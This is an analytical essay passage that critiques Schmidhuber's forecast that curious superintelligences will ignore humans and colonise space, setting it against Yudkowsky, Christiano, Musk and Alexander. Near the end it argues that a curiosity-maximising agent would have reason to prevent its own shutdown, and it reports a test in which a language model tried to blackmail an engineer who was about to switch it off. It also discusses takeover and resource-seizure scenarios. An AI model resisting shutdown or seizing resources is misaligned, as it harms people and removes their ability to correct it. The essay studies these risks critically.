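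Philosophers call something instrumentally valuable if it is good because of what it leads to, and finally valuable if it is good for its own sake. Most of the obvious reasons to value intelligence are instrumental. Intelligent people discover medicines, settle disputes and notice dangers. They also design better frauds, and few people think cleverness partly redeems a fraud. If intelligence is good because of what people do with it, then so is compression, and an agent should stop compressing when something else would do more good.

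The argument also shifts from how well something is compressed to how fast the compression is improving. The Hutter Prize and Huang and colleagues' study measure the first, as the number of bits a system needs for a given text, while Schmidhuber's reward measures the second. An astronomer who has understood gravity for 30 years still has the short code, but she is no longer making progress on it. If her understanding is what matters, progress was only the way she got there, and a world in which everyone already understood everything would be excellent, even though nothing in it would be interesting by Schmidhuber's measure.

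Maximising the level of compression instead would bring back the dark-room problem, because an agent could save billions of bits, compared with the raw data, just by recording zeros. The researchers' measures avoid this because someone else chooses the text. We may learn something from file size about a program that has to compress Wikipedia, but we learn very little about an agent that can choose its own data, whether zeros or the output of an encryption device.

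### A compressor with nobody inside

Orav and Knoll's program stores the Wikipedia file in about 14 million fewer bits than the previous record-holder. Their achievement may well be worth having for its own sake, and they presumably learned something about compression. But if the same program ran on a computer that nobody would ever look at, it would save just as many bits, and it is hard to see what would be good about that. The program has no experiences, as far as anyone can tell, and it doesn't understand anything.

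A defender could answer that better compressors would be conscious. In his 2008 paper, Schmidhuber suggests that an agent compressing its whole history will benefit from an internal symbol for itself, and that it could be called conscious when that symbol is active. If so, some curious agents would be conscious and the Wikipedia compressor would not. But then the value depends on consciousness as well as compression. Two agents could save the same number of bits while only one had any experiences, and most people would think that difference mattered more than the number of bits.

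A better defence starts from the value of knowledge. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), asks readers to imagine two worlds with equal virtue and pleasure, and with pleasure going equally to those who deserve it. In one, people understand the nature and laws of the universe far better. Ross thinks it obvious that this world is better, and concludes that knowledge is good in itself. He adds that knowing general principles is worth more than knowing isolated facts. Thomas Hurka, in *Perfectionism* (1993), similarly gives more weight to knowledge that is general and explains many other things a person knows.

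Knowledge of this kind usually compresses well. On Ross's view, the law of gravity is worth more than a list of planetary positions. The law also replaces most of the list. In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that people understand something better when they can produce more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. If he is right about what understanding is, and Ross is right that it is good in itself, then at least some compression is good in itself too.

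This is a reasonable view, and it explains why compression progress seemed attractive as a goal. But Ross's example concerns people who understand their universe, so it doesn't support valuing a compressor that has no mind. It also concerns how much they understand, not how fast they are learning. By contrast, the writer Gotthold Lessing said in 1778 that if God offered him all truth in one hand and only the striving for truth in the other, he would choose the striving, even if it meant that he would always be wrong. That is a good reason to value curiosity, but not compression progress, since a person who is always wrong makes none.

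Ross also listed knowledge as one good among several and thought moral virtue was better. Someone who accepts his view has a reason to want more people, and perhaps more machines, to understand the world, but not to give up justice or friendship for that understanding. They can also prefer one insight into how a disease works to any number of bits saved by compressing a file that nobody reads.

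## Forecasts that curious superintelligences will leave humans alone and go to space

Schmidhuber expects curious machines to become superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than any human, but doesn't expect them to do people much harm. He thinks they will study life for a while, lose interest in it, and spread into space, where most of the energy and raw material is. If he is right, the theory of what interests a learner is also a reason not to fear superintelligence.

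### How the forecast developed

Schmidhuber was less comforting in an early interview with the blogger XiXiDu (2011), *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. Asked how likely badly designed AI was to wipe out humanity, he answered, "Low for the next few months." He thought that at some point in the next few decades, human-level AI could well turn itself into something massively superhuman within hours or days. Quoting one of his papers, he added that once somebody publishes a practical recipe for self-improving AI, many users will give it goals that conflict with those of other people. Physics and the supply of resources would then determine which of these AIs multiply. He did not mention AIs going to space or losing interest in humans.

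By June 2017, space was central to Schmidhuber's forecasts. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports his keynote at the AI for Good Global Summit, where he said that an AI civilisation would set its own goals and cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, starting this century. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so the machines would have to spread at roughly a quarter of the speed of light. He expects AIs to travel by radio, but spacecraft would first have to carry receivers to the destinations.

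He set out the reasoning most fully later that year in Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, an essay under his own name, and repeated it in interviews. It comes to roughly this:

1. Curious AIs set their own goals.
2. They need matter and energy to build more machines, and almost all of both is away from the Earth.
3. They will therefore build self-replicating factories in space and spread outwards.
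4. Intelligent beings are mostly interested in others like themselves.
5. The AIs will therefore deal mainly with each other and have little to do with people.

In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) defended the same view and added that AIs that aren't free to choose their goals will never become as smart as those that are. He was still lecturing on self-replicating machines and the fate of the universe in May 2026, according to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026).

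The argument explains well why machines would go to space, but not why all of them would leave the Earth alone. They could get most of their resources from space and still take some from the Earth.

Schmidhuber's own forecast widens this gap, because he expects trillions of different AIs with partly conflicting goals rather than a single curious machine. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of AI, and each has a 99.9% chance of never wanting anything on Earth that people need. If the chances are independent, the probability that none ever will is only 37%. Some AIs might protect people from the others, but that would require an AI that cares about people, and the argument gives no reason to expect one.

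A reader of the 2011 interview, loup-vaillant, argued that if an AI can become massively superhuman within days, the first one to do so might take control before it has any competitors. Another reader replied that this depends on how fast the change is, since the world is large and an AI without a body would meet practical obstacles. If the first AI did take over, the outcome would depend on its goals, and a forecast about a varied population of AIs would no longer apply.

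### What the theory of interest predicts

Schmidhuber predicts that AIs will be fascinated by life at first and lose interest in people later. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that AIs will be "super interested" in humans as long as the AIs don't understand life and civilisation, and will then emigrate. He gave the same sequence on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Juergen Schmidhuber*) in December 2018, and said that in the long run there seemed to be some "protection through lack of interest".

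Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025) goes further, saying AI scientists will be "motivated to protect life". This phrase comes from a podcast episode summary, so it may be stronger than what Schmidhuber said.

The loss of interest follows from Schmidhuber's theory, in which things become boring once a learner has compressed them, but the theory doesn't imply the protection, even while the fascination lasts. His 2008 agent can earn reward from stored data, so it could record life on Earth and study the record elsewhere, without needing the originals to stay alive. A human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, and an agent could read one within 17 hours at Schmidhuber's rate of 10⁵ bits per second.

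Curiosity can also harm the things it is directed at. Biologists dissect animals and physicists smash particles together because this is often the quickest way to find out how something works.

A defender could point out that people, unlike a stored record, keep producing new songs, inventions and arguments. These would hold an AI's interest only while it learned something from them. Once it had a very good model of people, it would predict part of each new song and the rest would look random to it, and neither part would allow further compression. People would also have to compete with every other source of data, including the encryption device, which gives almost one bit of progress for every bit received.

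The theory gives only limited support to the idea that minds attend chiefly to their equals. An exact copy of an AI would be the least interesting thing it could meet, since the AI already has the code for it. Other AIs would interest it only if they had learned something different. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 interview with the Boston Consulting Group, Schmidhuber says similar beings also interest each other because they share goals and can therefore cooperate or compete, so politicians watch other politicians and frogs watch other frogs. But unlike frogs, which need other frogs to reproduce, a machine that can copy itself may not need anyone. Humans are also often curious about things quite unlike themselves, such as dinosaurs and black holes.

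### Ants and frogs

Schmidhuber's favourite evidence is how people treat simpler animals. He told BCG that people are smarter than ants but don't kill them for that reason, and that all the world's ants still weigh about as much as all its people.

The weight given for ants is probably too high. In 2022, Patrick Schultheiss, Sabine Nooten and colleagues estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, containing about 12 million tonnes of carbon, or around a fifth of the carbon in all living humans. But that is still about 2.5 million ants for each person, so Schmidhuber is right that human intelligence hasn't been a disaster for ants as a group.

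Human indifference to ants is often disastrous for a particular nest. Builders seldom check for ants before digging the foundations of a house, and the excavator destroys any nest in its way, although nobody on the site has anything against ants. In 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking made this point with the example of a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill, and he warned against putting humanity in the position of those ants.

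Mound-building wood ants in Germany are one exception. The law protects them, and specialists move threatened nests before construction starts. These ants survive because some people took an interest in them and got a law passed. Ants that nobody thinks about get no such help, so lack of interest does not protect them.

Ants also survive as a group for reasons that don't apply to people. They are tiny, breed fast and can live in a crack in the pavement. Eight billion people need farms, which take up more than a third of the world's land. If machines used that land or blocked its sunlight, people could starve even if the machines had no wish to kill them.

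The frogs that Schmidhuber mentions to The Hindu are a worse example for him. There are still lots of them, as he says, but a global assessment published in 2023 found that about 41% of amphibian species were threatened with extinction. Farming and other uses of their habitat are the most common threat to these species. In the same interview, Schmidhuber concedes that humans have exterminated many species by accident, some without knowing they existed. He mainly wants to rule out a war like those in the *Terminator* films, and he may well be right that there won't be one. But the accidental extinctions are a better comparison for his forecast, because the more intelligent species had lost interest in the others or never had any.

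### The cost of sparing the Earth

The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Schmidhuber uses a similar figure to argue that machines would go elsewhere, and people sometimes also argue that superintelligences could leave the Earth its light with little loss to themselves.

Yudkowsky answered this in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines machines that surround the Sun with solar collectors. If they left a gap for the Earth, they would lose the same fraction of the Sun's energy as $77 is of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault could afford to give $77 to almost anyone who asked, but he doesn't, because he would need a reason to give it beyond the amount being small.

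Trade probably wouldn't give superintelligences a reason to leave humans alone. Yudkowsky compares it to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if the biscuit were worth that much to him, he could buy one for less elsewhere. To keep their sunlight through trade, people would have to offer the machines something they couldn't make for themselves with that sunlight.

A better reply is that even a very weak motive to spare people would be enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that AIs might care slightly about the people they had dealt with, as humans often care a little about weaker creatures. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI willing to give people a billionth of its resources could leave them all their sunlight. This is a serious reason for hope, but it depends on the AI caring about people at all. A machine that maximised only compression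 progress would have no such motive after it had finished studying them, and it would have a small reason to take their sunlight too, since more energy means more computation.

A gap in the collectors might not be enough either, because the collectors would eventually have to release the energy they absorb as heat. If they were inside the Earth's orbit and released this heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy from them as it normally gets from the Sun. Together with the sunlight coming through the gap, this would double the energy the Earth receives, which a simple calculation suggests would raise its temperature by 50°C or more. The machines could easily send the heat in other directions, but they would have to do so deliberately, and according to Schmidhuber they would have lost interest in the Earth.

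The fraction is also very different for matter, since the Earth contains about half of the rock and metal in the four inner planets. The asteroid belt, where Schmidhuber expects many of the factories, has about 1/2,500 of the Earth's mass. Machines would probably start with asteroids and Mercury, because lifting material off the Earth takes more energy. But that might protect people only for a while, since about a week of the Sun's total output would be enough to take the whole Earth apart.

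Schmidhuber's 2011 remarks about competition make the problem worse. If the AIs with more resources multiply more, an unused planet is an opportunity for any AI willing to use it. Even if most AIs went elsewhere, some would probably still use Earth.

### Before the machines leave

The forecast is about the long run, and AIs will need the Earth until they can build factories elsewhere. Schmidhuber thinks this may take a while. In StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), a transcript of a podcast interview from July, he says that the turning point will come when a robot is just smart enough to operate all existing machines, because such robots could make more of themselves. Computing has become ten times cheaper every five years, but he estimates that walking robots have become only about three times better in 25 years. AIs may therefore spend a period much more intelligent than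 people but still reliant on power stations, mines and chip factories on Earth.

Schmidhuber told The Hindu that you should fear others when you share goals with them and have to fight over those goals. By that test, this early period looks like the dangerous one, because people and machines would compete for the same electricity and land. If machine industry started at 1% of humanity's energy use and doubled every year, it would match humanity's use in less than seven years.

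People would also be able to switch the machines off, which could matter more to an AI than sunlight. An agent that maximises the sum of its curiosity rewards over its whole future would lose nearly all of them if someone shut it down next week, so it would have a reason to prevent the shutdown whether or not it found people interesting.

Schmidhuber's reassurance about the near term rests mostly on commercial incentives. He estimates that 95% of AI research aims to make people's lives easier, because companies have to sell products that customers think are good for them. The other 5% is weapons research, and he sees no way to stop that arms race, although he worries more about hydrogen bombs. The commercial argument is reasonable for AIs that people use as tools, but it applies less to the self-driven AIs in his forecast, which by definition don't take orders from anyone.

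He could reply that the competition on Earth would be short. The machines would need to send only one small self-replicating factory to Mercury, and after 30 doublings there would be about a billion. The Earth would then be a tiny part of the machine economy. This is plausible if such factories are possible. But the AIs that stayed behind would have no reason to stop growing just because others had left. *Falling Walls* predicts that some AIs will stay fascinated with life, at least until they fully understand it.

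### Musk's plan for a curious AI

Elon Musk also starts from the idea of a curious AI, but he expects people to stay interesting to it, whereas Schmidhuber thinks machines will lose interest in people and then leave them alone. When Musk presented his company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be one that was as curious as possible and tried to understand the universe. He argued that such an AI would keep humanity because humanity is much more interesting than no humanity.

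The blogger Scott Alexander replied the same month in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan*. One of his objections is that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI a chosen goal, so a company that trained for curiosity might get something else. The noisy TV is a small example, since an agent designed to explore watched static instead.

Alexander also doubts that people would like living with an AI that really was curious. It might learn more by dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest than by leaving society intact. Even if it wanted to see what a flourishing civilisation looked like, it would eventually find out and want to try something else. He points out that scientists have built pleasant colonies for rats to see what would happen, and have also measured how long rats swim before they drown.

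Schmidhuber's theory supports Alexander here, because an observer learns less from each additional person. A pollster can estimate a country's opinions to within about three percentage points by asking 1,000 people, and needs hardly any more for a country ten times as large. An AI interested only in how people work might need no more than a few thousand of them.

Musk's comparison is also the wrong one for a maximiser. He often contrasts the Earth with Mars, which has rocks but no people, and most observers would find the Earth more interesting. But an AI that maximised interest would compare people with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy. It could find people more interesting than rocks and still replace them with something even more interesting.

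In late 2025, on the podcast of the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, Musk named truth, beauty and curiosity as the most important things for AI to value. He repeated that an AI would find it more interesting to see humanity continue than to exterminate it. This wider set of values may be an improvement, since an AI that appreciated beauty might want to preserve some things it already understood. But it would also need to see beauty in people who are free to live as they choose, not just in an attractive sample of them. If designers knew how to give an AI a taste that precise, they could probably teach it to care about people directly.

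### Forecast and approval

Schmidhuber predicts that machines will take over the spread of intelligence, and he seems to welcome it. In *Falling Walls*, he writes that humans won't play a significant role in this, adds "But that's OK", and asks readers not to think of humans as the crown of creation. At the AI for Good summit, he called it a privilege to witness the beginnings of this process. In 2024, he described an intelligent cosmos as his long-term hope for AI.

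The forecast could be accurate without the outcome being good. Schmidhuber approves of the outcome mainly because he sees it as a step towards higher complexity in the universe, comparable to the origin of life. But complexity isn't good in itself. For example, a tax code can become much more complex without making anyone better off.

More troublingly, Schmidhuber asks in the 2011 interview which values are "good" and answers, "The survivors will define this in hindsight". This is believable as a prediction, because the survivors will write the books on ethics. But if he means that survival determines which values really are good, then a regime could make its values good by killing everyone who disagreed. His answer also doesn't help people who have to decide now what kind of AI to build.

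Schmidhuber's point may have been more practical. He had just argued that attempts to make sure there are only friendly AIs "seem doomed", since anyone with the recipe could plug in any goal. Another reader, jimrandomh, agreed but was shocked that Schmidhuber hadn't gone on to conclude that nobody should publish such a recipe. If survival determines which values win, people who care about their values have more reason to be careful about what they release.

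Schmidhuber expects people to go on inventing new jobs and enjoying each other's company while the machines do something else. At the end of the 2018 podcast, he said that humans might be the first intelligent life in their part of the universe and had better not spoil this with a nuclear war. But he had also once said that anyone who chooses to stay human "will not be a major decision maker", and when the host of the 2026 interview read this back to him, he replied that his opinion hadn't changed. According to *Falling Walls*, even people who upload their minds to computers will have to change beyond recognition to compete. Being left alone would then mean depending forever on the choices of machines that people couldn't influence.

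In approving of this future, he also leaves out how the machines would fare. In the same 2026 interview, he claims that learning robots have felt pain since about 1990, because they receive negative signals that they try to avoid. Many people would deny that this is pain. But if he is right, his trillions of AIs in intense competition could suffer on an enormous scale, and anyone who looks forward to that future would have to take their suffering into account.

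### How much an expert's word is worth

Schmidhuber has worked on curious machines since 1990, and by his account, his fellow students called him crazy when he predicted that AI would overtake human intelligence. This record is some evidence that he understands what learning systems can become able to do, but much weaker evidence about what goals superintelligent systems will have. Nobody has ever observed such a system, so no forecast of its goals has been tested.

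Other pioneers disagree with him. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Geoffrey Hinton compares the present situation to raising a cute tiger cub, which people should worry about because it will grow up. Hinton also cites a language model that tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to switch it off. Anthropic's testers had written the scenario, which was fictional, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in real use. But it is still evidence from observing a machine, whereas the claim that AIs will lose interest in people is inferred from a theory.

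When experts with similar credentials contradict each other, one expert's belief is a poor guide to the truth. A commenter on the 2011 interview went further, writing that a survey of experts in 1960 would probably have predicted human-level AI for about 1980. Another commenter, jmmcd, replied that XiXiDu was trying to find out what researchers think about AI risk, not whether the risk exists. Schmidhuber's interviews are excellent evidence of what researchers think. On whether the risk exists, his reasons matter more than his reputation, and they have hardly changed since 2017, so hearing them again in 2024 and 2026 shouldn't make anyone more confident.

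Experiments with curious agents support part of the forecast. Oudeyer and colleagues' robots moved on from toys they had mastered, as Schmidhuber would expect. But they had nothing to gain by taking the old toys apart. In the game Crafter, an agent needs stone to make better tools, so it has a reason to keep digging up stone long after it has nothing left to learn about it.
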